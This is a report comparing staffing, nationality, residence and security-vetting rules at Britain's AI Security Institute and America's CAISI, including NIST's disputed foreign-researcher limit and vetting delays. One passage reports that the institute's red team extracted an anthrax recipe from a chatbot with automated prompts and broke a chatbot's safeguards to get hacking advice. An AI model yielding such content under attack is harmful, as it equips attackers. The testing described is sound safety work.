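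The two expressions of interest are weaker evidence about vetting than the adverts for actual posts, because AISI was collecting names for future vacancies. Someone who registered in November might later be offered a post that required SC. But the cyber team's general invitation and its advert for a programme manager suggest that AISI sets vetting levels by post rather than by team, so two colleagues on the same project could face different requirements.

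AISI does not give its reasons for each level, but the duties suggest some. The chemistry and biology manager would deal with the Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory on technical matters, and would work out when researchers needed access to classified computers. AISI asked for someone comfortable "working within classified constraints". The security engineer would help build the controls that protect AISI's models and data, and so could do a lot of damage without opening a SECRET file.

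The standard security paragraph in the institute's job adverts states the minimum for all staff, and a higher requirement for a particular post overrides it. In the old biology advert, the institute required DV, then a few lines later included the standard paragraph, which asked for BPSS and said that eligibility for CTC was preferred. Anyone who read only that paragraph could be badly misled about the clearance the post required.

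The adverts do not show that AISI has tightened its vetting since it became the AI Security Institute. The older of the two chemistry and biology posts was open only to UK nationals with DV, and the newer one to people of any nationality with SC. This would suggest that vetting had loosened if the posts were comparable, but the older one was for a scientist leading research and the newer one for a manager organising it. The remaining adverts all date from the second half of 2026, too short a period to reveal a trend. The older advert does suggest that at least one research post was closed to foreign nationals before ministers renamed the institute.

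In the old advert, the institute said it recruited "on the basis of fair and open competition". AISI left that sentence out of all five 2026 adverts. The omission may reflect the Commission's exceptions, but it doesn't prove that AISI filled any of these posts by exception.

### Two years in Britain, or five?

For SC, AISI's careers page lists two or more years of recent UK residence, but the three adverts that make SC a condition normally require five. For DV, the careers page and the chemistry and biology advert broadly agree on about ten years.

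The UK government's guidance on vetting levels sets no minimum period of UK residence for SC or DV clearance, and other departments have chosen their own. HM Treasury's *Security and Nationality Requirements* sets a normal minimum of three years. The Foreign Office requires its staff to be British citizens who have lived in the UK for at least two of the previous ten years, with exceptions for some people who were abroad on official service or with family.

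AISI has not publicly explained the difference. The careers page may give the shortest period that vetting officials are likely to accept, while the adverts give what AISI prefers for those posts. Possibly nobody has reconciled the two texts. For applicants to these posts, the five-year figure is the safer guide because AISI directs them to the advert for the vetting requirements, although "normally" leaves room for exceptions.

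The gap matters most to people who have been in Britain between two and five years. They will include many foreign doctoral students and many researchers who came to work for London's AI companies. Someone who arrived for a four-year doctorate would meet the careers page's two-year condition for SC halfway through, but would finish the degree a year short of the five years in the adverts. A British researcher who had spent the previous three years at a company in California would also fall short of five years, despite meeting every nationality rule.

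### Where the staff came from

The rules have let AISI hire people from very different backgrounds. The New York Times reported in May, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the institute had about 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but did not report how many came from each. Beaumont, who was running AISI at the time, described its experts as "drawn from around the world" in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025).

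By November, the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. AISI says they came from laboratories in industry, universities and non-profit organisations. It mentions the national security community only when it describes its policy, operations and strategy teams, which also include people from the prime minister's office and start-ups. If that description is accurate, most of the people with experience of secret work joined the non-technical side, where the nationality rules are also stricter. AISI gives no numbers to confirm this.

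The best-documented foreign member of staff is Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to his profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme, he studied computer science at Harvard and founded a student AI safety group there. He is also a doctoral student at Oxford, supervised by Yarin Gal, a former research director of AISI.

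Davies's team does sensitive work. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts use thousands of automated prompts to get a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot. The red team had also recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The newspaper did not report whether Davies has a clearance or which exception allowed AISI to employ him. His position shows that a foreigner can lead tests on dangerous subjects at AISI, but not that he can see everything the government knows about them.

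Pay also limits who joins. AISI offers most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, made up of a civil service base salary and a "technical talent allowance". At the top of the scale in November 2026, the allowance was £68,525, nearly half of the total. Even with the allowance, salaries remain far below those at the leading AI companies. Many employees turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times, and some described their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty".

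Even so, AISI has attracted people from the companies whose models it tests. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an analysis by the American think tank CEPA, says that AISI recruited leading researchers from Google DeepMind and other laboratories and that this helped companies trust it. Pawan Mudigonda, one of AISI's two research directors, was a research scientist at DeepMind. The other, Chris Summerfield, still leads a laboratory at Oxford. Jade Leung, who was chief technology officer until September 2026, had previously led the governance team at OpenAI.

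### Who has led the institute

A former intelligence official ran AISI for almost a year. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025, replacing the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had moved to a more senior post in DSIT. The AI news publication Transformer revealed the appointment in October in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and AISI then confirmed it.

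Beaumont has experience in both security and AI research. Transformer quoted AISI as saying that he had led an AI research laboratory and advised on security and defence policy in London and Washington. According to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont* biography, he also worked on crises during major terrorist incidents and oversaw efforts to adopt AI responsibly.

The publication Transformer wrote that his appointment appeared to "cement AISI's focus on national security". Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a further step towards security and defence. It gave AISI a leader who knew the intelligence agencies well, but the post was temporary, and ministers had changed the institute's priorities seven months before he arrived.

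In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete would succeed Beaumont as director and that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ. De Zoete had founded a technology company, advised the prime minister on AI, and helped to set up the institute.

Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He had been at the institute from the beginning, although UKTN described him as joining it. According to his UK government biography, he was head of safety at the taskforce that became AISI and later led its technical research and evaluation teams. He was a career civil servant managing machine-learning researchers, and had earlier worked on the government's responses to Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.

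Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would remain as vice-chair, alongside Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute. By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell had written the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors.

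In July 2026 the UK government announced that it would divide DSIT's work among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent in November. Once the transfer is complete, the Cabinet Office will decide what vetting each AISI post needs. The government also plans to move the vetting service into a new body, the OneGov Delivery Agency, within the wider group of Cabinet Office organisations. It did not say in the fact sheet whether AISI would keep the recruitment exceptions that the Commission had granted to DSIT.

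## Who can work at the US institute?

The US institute normally employs only American citizens, while AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. Foreign researchers can still work at NIST, the US institute's parent agency, as guests who are not on the government payroll. In early 2026 NIST managers told staff that most of these guests could stay no longer than three years, but NIST's acting director then denied that the limit existed. In April the US institute, then called CAISI, lost a new director within days of his arrival, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, an AI company in dispute with the Trump administration.

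### Citizenship and federal jobs

CAISI's Applied Systems team, which studies how AI systems perform in real use, advertised for a research scientist in December 2025. NIST's job notice, *Apply on USAJobs*, states "US Citizenship required" but does not mention a clearance. The scientist therefore had to be a citizen even if the job involved no secret documents. Most of the duties, such as designing evaluations and finding faults in existing benchmarks, would be familiar to a university researcher. The salary was between $120,579 and $195,200 a year, and the scientist could work in Washington or San Francisco.

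The citizenship requirement reflects general federal rules. Executive Order 11935 of 1976 reserves jobs in the competitive service, the main part of the federal civil service, for US citizens and non-citizen nationals, most of whom come from American Samoa. Agencies can make exceptions when they cannot find a qualified citizen. But Congress's annual spending laws also bar agencies from paying most non-citizens for work in the continental United States, with exemptions for some groups, including certain permanent residents who are seeking citizenship.

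A Canadian who has just finished a doctorate at Stanford could apply for a technical or policy job at AISI in London, but she could not normally take a job at CAISI's nearby office in San Francisco. Even if NIST hired her under an exception, she could not normally hold a clearance, because that also requires US citizenship.

### Direct hire

NIST has more freedom over how it chooses people than over who is eligible. In 2026 it advertised three CAISI posts under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip much of the usual competition when it has a severe shortage of candidates. NIST does not score and rank the applicants or give veterans their usual preference. It refers everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the hiring official. Federal employees who have lost their jobs in other parts of government can still claim priority if they are well qualified.

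Direct hire can shorten selection, as can the exceptions that the Civil Service Commission granted to AISI, but neither changes the nationality rules or the vetting. Successful applicants for all three posts had to pass a drug test, disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that, and be suitable for federal employment. NIST could extend the appointments up to four years without another competition.

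NIST also warned that it might impose a one-year trial period. The job would then end automatically unless the agency certified in writing that continued employment "advances the public interest". The agency could consider its own needs as well as the person's performance. Leaving a permanent job for one of these posts would therefore be a considerable risk for a researcher.

### Three adverts from 2026

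The three posts all involved national-security testing, but NIST made a clearance a condition of only one in its description of the job.

| Post | Main work | Clearance in the job description | Experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber expert | Making tests of AI hacking ability reflect how real attackers work | Current TS/SCI | A degree in computer science or a related subject, and a year of advanced work on offensive hacking |
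| Member of technical staff, Frontier Assessment | Testing US and foreign AI systems and tracking foreign competition | None mentioned | A year of machine-learning or software work at the right level; a degree does not count |
| Biology specialist | Testing AI models built for biology | None mentioned | A year of research on such models at the right level; a degree does not count |

For the cyber post, NIST would consider only people with a current TS/SCI clearance, which covers top-secret intelligence material, because the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". It called this a "selective placement factor", a condition applicants must meet whatever their other qualifications. The person hired would compare the hacking techniques of AI models with the tactics of real adversaries, plan tests around the most serious threats to the country, and brief senior officials.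 Someone who had never seen the intelligence on those adversaries could do only part of this work.

The Frontier Assessment post was broader. NIST wanted someone to run machine-learning experiments, build testing software and compare American AI systems with foreign ones, including their performance in "domains relevant to national security". The person would also help other teams assess cyber, biological and chemical risks.

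For the biology post, NIST sought someone to test specialised models, such as those that design or predict the structure of biological molecules. The work included adapting the models for testing, assembling reference data, calculating how uncertain the results were and judging what they meant for biosecurity. NIST advertised the post at two grades. The lower grade required experience building or testing such models and an understanding of their security implications. NIST's examples of qualifications for the higher grade were recognition as a technical authority and having written a widely used benchmark or model. NIST would read only the first two pages of a CV.

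NIST did not mention a clearance in the duties or qualifications for the Frontier Assessment and biology posts. The successful applicants might still need one. USAJOBS, the federal jobs website, shows a post's clearance level and who may apply in a summary panel separate from the main text. But for the cyber post, which required a clearance from the first day, NIST said so twice in the main text. People without a clearance could probably at least apply for the other two posts.

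The biology advert contrasts with the old British one for a technical lead on biological and chemical models, which required DV and was open only to UK nationals. The two posts are not equivalent, because the British one involved leading the research. The difference may also reflect how the US government divides the work, since CAISI leads on unclassified tests and can leave some of the classified biology work to other agencies.

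### Why an existing clearance is a stricter condition

When AISI advertises a post that needs SC, it chooses a candidate and then sponsors their vetting. For the CAISI cyber post, NIST accepted only people who had already been vetted for another employer. Outsiders could not get cleared in advance, because individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own.

Suppose two Americans are equally good at finding flaws in software, but one has spent five years doing it for an AI company with no classified contracts and the other for the National Security Agency. Both might easily pass the same investigation, but only the second could apply for the CAISI post. NIST also specified a "current" clearance, so a lapsed one would not be enough.

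By requiring an existing TS/SCI clearance for the cyber post, NIST gets someone who can read the relevant intelligence without waiting for an investigation. How many good candidates such a requirement excludes depends on the field. Military and intelligence agencies and their contractors employ many people who know how to break into computers, so a good number of suitable candidates for the cyber post will already hold TS/SCI. Far fewer machine-learning researchers do, so the same requirement for the Frontier Assessment post would probably have excluded most of the people NIST hoped to attract. Even for the cyber post, the requirement worsened the severe shortage of candidates that NIST had cited to justify direct hire.

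### Guest researchers and non-profit groups

People can also work with CAISI without joining the government. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025, mentions "guest researcher arrangements" and "non-profit collaborations" alongside federal hiring. It does not give the terms of either, but NIST has general rules for associates, the people who work at NIST without being its employees.

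The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined those rules in *Strengthening Disclosure Requirements and Assessing Training Could Improve Research Security* (2023). NIST divides associates into domestic associates, who are US citizens, and foreign associates, who are not. Foreign associates include permanent residents (green card holders) and people with asylum. They may come from a university, company, non-profit organisation or foreign government agency, and may stay for weeks or years. A NIST employee sponsors each associate and is responsible for the security side of the visit.

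Many of the students and recent graduates come through the NIST Professional Research Experience Program, which NIST runs with partner universities. A foreign doctoral student can thus work in a government laboratory for years while formally employed by a university, which often pays the student from a NIST grant.

NIST was already checking foreign associates more closely than domestic ones at the time of GAO's review. It asked foreign associates about their employers, other appointments, research funding and any part in a foreign talent recruitment programme, through which another government recruits scientists. It asked Americans only about their employers and affiliations. GAO considered this a weakness, because Americans can also have worrying ties abroad, and recommended that NIST ask them for more information. From fiscal year 2020 to 2022, NIST rated only 10 foreign associate applicants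 as medium or high risk.

A researcher at a non-profit group could come to CAISI as an associate under these rules. The group could presumably also run tests on its own computers without its staff becoming associates, but NIST has not explained which arrangement CAISI uses. Foreign researchers could not normally do classified work under either arrangement, but they could contribute to some of the other projects on CAISI's list, such as developing better statistics for AI tests or studying whether AI makes people more productive.

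### The three-year limit

NIST revised its guidance on research security in November 2025. *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025) added a matrix for grading the risks of working with foreign scientists, and kept the aim of gaining from "the best foreign talent available" while protecting American research. According to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news organisation in Colorado, where NIST has one of its two main campuses, the matrix treats research ties to universities or military bodies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria as signs of high risk.

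Two months later, NIST managers began to describe a policy that sorted people by country of origin. Boulder Reporting Lab revealed it on 12 February 2026, relying on anonymous sources inside NIST, who described these terms:

- Foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would have access to NIST's laboratories for two years, with a possible extension of one year.
- Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, would have to approve every agreement personally.
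- Laboratory leaders would have to show that no qualified American was available before they took on a foreign researcher.
- Burkhardt would review researchers from "high risk" countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, by 31 March, those from "medium risk" countries by 30 September, and those from "low risk" countries, including Britain and other close allies, by 31 December.

NIST did not give its researchers any of this in writing. Several researchers told the magazine Physics Today that James Kushmerick, who ran the agency's Physical Measurement Laboratory, had confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February. The magazine's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) also reported that time already spent at NIST would count towards the three years, and that scientists understood the limit to cover green-card holders. A science doctorate in the US usually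 takes at least five years, so no foreign student could expect to complete one at NIST, and those in their fourth year would already be over the limit.

Managers had already barred foreign associates from the laboratories at weekends, on federal holidays and after 7 p.m. unless a federal employee escorted them, an internal source told Boulder Reporting Lab (2026). That rule could seriously inconvenience anyone whose experiment runs overnight.

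On 17 February, NIST's press office told reporters that the policy was a "proposed update" to its criteria for protecting American science and was not final. It said the criteria would help ensure that foreign associates added value and posed as little risk as possible to the country, and that the programme was meant for "short-term collaborations". However, some foreign researchers had been at NIST for ten years or more. Researchers told reporters that managers were already changing agreements, and supervisors had told some students that their permission to work at NIST would end on 31 March.

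The case for tighter rules is that foreign governments try to obtain American research through scientific partnerships, as GAO accepted in its review. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman, warned at a hearing in January that the US risked "educating our competitors". Kushmerick told the same hearing that quantum science, one of NIST's main fields, did not have "enough domestic or even international talent" to fill its jobs. Weeks later, he explained to his staff why many of the international researchers might have to leave.

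Opponents in the laboratories said the policy would waste years of work. Foreign researchers led some projects and had built the equipment for others, and nobody was ready to replace them. A senior scientist told Physics Today that managers had suggested hiring an American for any important role, having a foreigner train that person, and then getting rid of the foreigner.

### What Congress asked

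Two Democrats on the House of Representatives' science committee, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked whether the policy existed, how NIST had developed it and whether it applied to other Commerce Department agencies. They also asked whether NIST had already acted against anyone and whether a laboratory could appeal. They told Burkhardt to stop until Congress could consider whether the changes were necessary.

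Lofgren and McClain Delaney accepted that NIST had to protect sensitive research, but argued that the reported policy went far beyond what GAO had recommended. They also warned that secrecy could lead worried researchers to leave before anyone told them to. Their letter isn't independent evidence of the three-year limit, because the lawmakers took the details from Boulder Reporting Lab's article and called the policy "rumored" themselves. They had heard other rumours but did not repeat them.

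Their staff had first sent questions on 28 January, with a deadline of 13 February. NIST missed that deadline and the new one of 25 February. As Stephenson (2026) explained, Democrats were in the minority in the House and could not force the agency to answer.

### How many people?

NIST did not tell Physics Today how many people the policy would affect. The available figures come from different sources and count different groups.

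| Figure | Who it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 | Foreign guest researchers at NIST | An anonymous official, in Boulder Reporting Lab |
| At least half of those | Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who could be affected | The same official |
| Several hundred | Non-citizens on the two main campuses | Estimates by NIST researchers, in Physics Today |
| About 800 a year | Foreign associates in research, on average since 2013 | GAO |
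| 64 | 33 students from the universities of Colorado and Maryland, plus 20 postdoctoral researchers and 11 senior scientists from Maryland | Physics Today |

The figures of 500 and 800 could both be right, because GAO counted everyone who worked with NIST over a year and many associates stay only for weeks or months. But the official's figure of 500 may also be too low. The official put NIST's total at nearly 6,000 people, including associates, while the numbers in Physics Today add up to 6,000 at the Maryland campus and another 1,500 in Boulder. If the official counted only the Maryland campus, the total number of foreign guests would be more than 500.

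The limit also did not threaten everyone in those totals equally. It posed little risk to a visitor who planned to stay for six months, but a doctoral student had far more to lose. A few hundred people is a reasonable estimate of those at risk, though no public document confirms it.

### The denial of 6 March, and after

Senior managers began to soften their position on 24 February, when they told scientists that the decisions were not final, according to a NIST physicist quoted by Physics Today. On 6 March Burkhardt sent researchers their first written message on the subject. He wrote that there was "no explicit ban" on foreign associates from any country and no "mandated time limit or cap" on how long they could stay. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) described this as an apparent retreat.

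Burkhardt's email does not make clear whether NIST dropped a policy it had begun to apply or whether managers acted too early on a proposal. His wording would also allow NIST to refuse people individually without a general rule. Researchers said that managers had stopped changing agreements and had told them the 31 March deadline no longer applied. But NIST had not restored the original end dates of the agreements it had already shortened, and some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. Burkhardt added that NIST was still reviewing its security procedures, so the rules could change again.

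The day before the email, senators questioned Arvind Raman, Trump's nominee to run NIST. Raman, who immigrated from India, said he had seen only press reports and was "not aware of any policy". He promised that NIST would have access to the best talent, with safeguards for research security. He would not promise to keep the university programme or to let current doctoral students finish their work.

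Raman became director on 30 June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so any decision on the unfinished criteria passed to him. In August the White House published a science and technology strategy that was friendlier to foreign scientists. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) quotes the strategy's aim of "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security, and contrasts it with the previous year's National Security Strategy, which said that global talent "undercuts American workers". The new strategy sets general policy and does not settle what happens at NIST. It remains unclear whether NIST restored the shortened agreements or adopted final criteria.

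### Did the dispute affect CAISI?

No source shows that the dispute affected CAISI. The lawmakers' letter did not mention the institute, and neither did the accounts of the policy in Boulder Reporting Lab and Physics Today. The researchers who described losing colleagues worked mainly in physics, especially quantum science.

The policy could still have affected CAISI, which is part of NIST and was inviting guest researchers only weeks before managers began to talk about a limit. A rule for all of NIST's foreign associates would presumably have covered any at CAISI, but NIST has not said how many, if any, CAISI had. CAISI's employees were not at risk, because the policy concerned associates, and citizenship rules already kept most foreigners out of federal jobs. The news in February might have deterred foreign AI researchers from applying as guests, but there is no public evidence that it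 did.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the administration pushed him out four days into the job. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. His removal apparently had nothing to do with citizenship or vetting.

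Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cited a similar report in The Hill, which said the White House had forced him out because of those ties. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models in autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the government were fighting over this in court.

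The Commerce Department gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when it selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and who left CAISI in July.

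In both accounts, the department chose Burns and then replaced him almost at once. The accounts differ on whether he had started the job, and the department did not publicly confirm that Anthropic was the reason. If the press reports are right, the objection was to his having worked at Anthropic, and probably not to a financial conflict of interest, since he had already given up his shares. The administration also did not object to CAISI dealing with Anthropic, which renegotiated its testing agreement with the institute and was still one of its partners in May.

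None of these accounts mentions a clearance. Burns's removal, as reported, was a political judgement about who should lead the institute, and a clearance would not have protected him.

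## How many researchers do the rules exclude, and how long does vetting take?

Neither institute publishes how many people it turns away because of nationality, residence or vetting, so outsiders can't tell how many researchers the rules exclude. British officials aim to finish most SC cases within 25 days and most DV cases within 95. In early 2026, excluding the slowest 10%, the US government took an average of 85 days to process Secret-level cases and 148 days for Top Secret ones. But many candidates need years of residence or a different citizenship before vetting speed matters.

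### Why the excluded are hard to count

The US citizenship rule excludes most foreign nationals, and the requirement for a current TS/SCI clearance excludes most American machine-learning researchers. AISI's residence conditions exclude recent arrivals and some Britons who have lived abroad.

The share of AI researchers or doctoral students who come from other countries is a poor guide to who could work at either institute, though it is commonly used to estimate the rules' effect. A study that sorts researchers by where they took their first degree counts a naturalised American who studied in Beijing as foreign, although she can hold a US clearance. Statistics on students with temporary visas undercount the people excluded, because they leave out green-card holders, who normally can't take a federal job.

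Nationality is even less informative in Britain, because AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. The number of foreign doctoral students at British universities is therefore a poor guide to how many AISI must refuse. Length of residence would be more useful. Of two Indian students, one in her sixth year in the UK and one who arrived last month, only the first would normally meet the residence condition for an SC post.

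The institutes' records would also undercount the people affected, because a researcher who reads "US Citizenship required" in a job notice is unlikely to apply. The several hundred foreign guest scientists at NIST give some idea of the scale, since NIST considers them useful enough to host but could not normally employ them.

### British vetting times

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) aims to complete 85 per cent of routine CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 per cent of routine DV cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Departments can ask UKSV to prioritise up to 3 per cent of their requests.

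These targets are thresholds, not averages. If UKSV meets the first target, the median for CTC and SC together is at most 25 days. The slowest 15 per cent could still take months, and because UKSV combines the two levels, quick CTC cases could hide slower SC ones. Researchers who have lived in several countries may well be among the slow cases, since the complexity of a person's background affects how long the checks take.

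UKSV has missed the targets badly in the past. It finished only 7 per cent of DV cases on time in April 2022, and 15 per cent of CTC and SC cases that September. By November the figures had risen to 54 per cent for DV and 36 per cent for CTC and SC, according to the National Audit Office.

Ministers say the problem is over, but Members of Parliament have had little success in getting the actual vetting times. Dan Jarvis (2025), then a Cabinet Office minister, said in the written answer *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that UKSV had completed a recovery programme in April 2024 and was meeting all its targets. When one MP asked for the average time at each level in the latest month, Jarvis (2025), in *Vetting*, replied that UKSV continued to meet its targets. Another asked what share of CTC and SC cases had met the 25-day mark in each of the previous six months. Jarvis (2025), in *Government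 Departments*, repeated the assurance and gave no percentages. The following April, Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, said that releasing detailed performance data could prejudice national security.

The British evidence therefore consists of targets and a minister's statement that officials are meeting them, because the 2022 results are too old to describe the service now. Officials review the targets regularly, so those may have changed too, although one regulator was still quoting 95 days for DV in May 2024.

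The target may be a minimum, because another organisation may make its own decision after UKSV has finished. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) says the regulator aims to decide within a further 95 days, so someone applying there could wait 190 days even if both organisations are on schedule. Government guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, says that UKSV, the employing department or a shared security unit may take the final decision. AISI does not tell applicants which of these decides, so it's unclear whether they face a second wait.

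### American vetting times

The US government publishes much more, but in several versions. The fullest is the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting. For January to March 2026, the report gives a mean of 85 days for the tier that includes Secret clearances and 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret. Both means cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, the measure Congress set in 2004. The projected means for the next quarter were 82 and 146 days. The count starts when an agency begins to collect the applicant's information and ends when the decision appears in a government database.

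Employees of defence contractors wait longer. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, gave 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025, again for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Officials then switched to averaging every case, and ClearanceJobs reported 197 and 243 days on the new measure for April to June 2026. Some of the increase comes from adding the slowest tenth of cases, so we can't tell from these figures how much slower the process became.

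| What officials measured | Period | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, government-wide, mean of fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, contractors, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole process, contractors, mean of all cases | April–June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Investigation only, mean of all cases | April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
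| Preliminary decision that lets a person start work | April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |

The US institute's staff are federal employees, so the government-wide figures are the closest guide to how long their vetting takes. Those figures are well above the council's targets of 40 days for the Secret tier and 75 for the Top Secret tier. The Top Secret mean had fallen sharply, though, from 205 days a quarter earlier. The council warned that a growing backlog could slow investigations again.

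For contractors, deciding whether to grant a clearance now takes longer than the investigation. In the Top Secret cases that ClearanceJobs described, the investigation took an average of 97 days and the decision took 126. For Secret cases, the averages were 59 and 117 days. Hiring more investigators would therefore shorten only part of the wait.

Official figures for investigation times differ. The main quarterly report gives 49 days for the fastest 90 per cent of investigations at the Secret tier and 67 at Top Secret. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 40 and 60 days for the same quarter. GAO examined the statistics that officials used to oversee clearances in mid-2024 and found inaccurate and incomplete figures, a calculation error by DCSA, and time at the start of the process that nobody was measuring.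 In a separate review, GAO found that agencies had missed their time goals for nearly every phase, and that initial Top Secret cases had tended to take longer from 2022 to 2025.

Britain's 25 days is a deadline for 85 per cent of cases, while America's 85 days is an average that excludes the slowest cases. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that British vetting is three times as fast.

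### What the wait costs

About 80 per cent of people being vetted for US government jobs can start work after a preliminary decision, while the investigation continues, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter, however. The preliminary decision rests on quick checks such as fingerprints. It would not help with CAISI's cyber post, because NIST wanted the new hire to have access to classified intelligence from the first day.

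The AI Security Institute's advert for a cyber programme manager makes appointment conditional on completing SC clearance, so the vetting delay comes before the job begins. In exceptional cases, the UK government allows other staff supervised access to SECRET material with BPSS alone.

The 148-day wait for Top Secret clearance is about a tenth of the four years that a CAISI appointment can last, but about 40 per cent of the one-year trial period. The share of the trial period matters more to a new employee who has to prove her worth while she waits for access to the relevant files. A 25-day SC check would be a minor delay in either case. AISI does not state the contract length in its programme manager advert.

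The same wait is long compared with the pace of AI development. Leading companies now release major models every few months, so a specialist who begins Top Secret vetting when a developer hands over one model for testing may get her clearance around the time the next one arrives. Some tests take only hours, as the red team's attack on OpenAI's chatbot did, and whole rounds of testing can finish while one person is still being vetted. An institute can avoid most of this delay by vetting people before it needs them, but it must then predict which researchers will need access to secrets.

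Vetting also burdens candidates. British guidance advises applicants not to leave their current jobs until they have clearance and a start date. UKSV won't give an exact timescale, so a doctoral student with an offer from a company can't tell that company when she will know the result. If officials refuse clearance, they may be unable to explain why, and an applicant without a job offer has no right of appeal.

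### Four candidates

Suppose four people are interested in three jobs: an AISI technical post that requires no vetting beyond BPSS, an AISI post that requires SC, and CAISI's cyber post. The first candidate is an American who has just finished a machine-learning doctorate, has no clearance and would move to London. The second is an Indian national who has lived in London for four years. The third is a Briton who has just returned from six years in California. The fourth is a former US intelligence analyst who has a current TS/SCI clearance and has never lived in Britain. None of them has a second nationality.

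The table shows the condition that decides each case, assuming that AISI considers all four good enough for its posts.

| Candidate | AISI post without vetting | AISI post requiring SC | CAISI cyber post |
|---|---|---|---|
| American graduate | Eligible, with a visa | No UK residence; five years normally expected | No TS/SCI |
| Indian national | Eligible, with the right to work | One year short of five | Not a US citizen, so no TS/SCI |
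| Returning Briton | Eligible | No recent UK residence | Not a US citizen, so no TS/SCI |
| Former analyst | Eligible, with a visa | No UK residence | Clearance met; degree and hacking experience decide |

Nationality doesn't bar any of the four candidates from the first AISI post. But AISI prefers people who are eligible for CTC, and only the Indian candidate has the two years of UK residence that CTC usually requires. Managers decide how much weight to give this preference, and in a close contest it could lead them to reject the American or the Briton.

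The Indian candidate also comes closest to qualifying for the SC post. He has lived in Britain for four years. AISI mentions two years' residence on its careers page, but in its SC adverts it "normally" asks for five. That wording allows exceptions, so AISI could put him forward now, and UKSV would have four years of British records to examine. Otherwise he could apply again in a year. If he got the post, his citizenship might still keep him from seeing UK EYES ONLY documents.

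The Briton could read UK EYES ONLY documents once cleared, but he is in a weaker position for the same job because his recent bank, police and employment records are in California. Short UK residence is not an automatic bar, so AISI might still sponsor him. The vetters would decide how much American evidence is enough, and he can't find out in advance.

Departments have considerable power over such cases. Jarvis (2026) said in *Public Appointments* that departments, not UKSV, are accountable for appointments and for managing the risks that vetting reveals. In April 2026 the prime minister ordered a review of developed vetting under Sir Adrian Fulford. The review was to include cases where departments may have overridden UKSV's recommendations. The *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) links the review to the case of Peter Mandelson. It was not about AI researchers, but it could make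 departments more cautious about exceptions.

The analyst's American clearance does not replace a British one. The AI Security Institute's advert for a programme manager mentions that strong candidates may have existing clearances, without specifying the country, but the post still requires UK SC. For that post, she is therefore in the same position as the American graduate. The institute might seek an exception because of her years of handling secrets, if British vetters could check enough of her past.

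She is the only one of the four who meets the first condition for CAISI's cyber post. NIST would then check her degree and offensive hacking experience. An analyst who spent her career writing about foreign elections would fail that check. If she qualifies, her clearance should transfer fairly quickly. Transfers within the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, take up to two days, but the Performance Accountability Council has no comparable figure for a move to the Commerce Department.

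NIST can do much less to help the other three. Even an official who admired the American graduate's research could not sponsor her for this post. The Indian and the Briton would first have to become American citizens, which takes years, and then find another employer to get them cleared.

Faster SC vetting by UKSV would do little for any of the four, because they would still have lived in Britain for less than five years.

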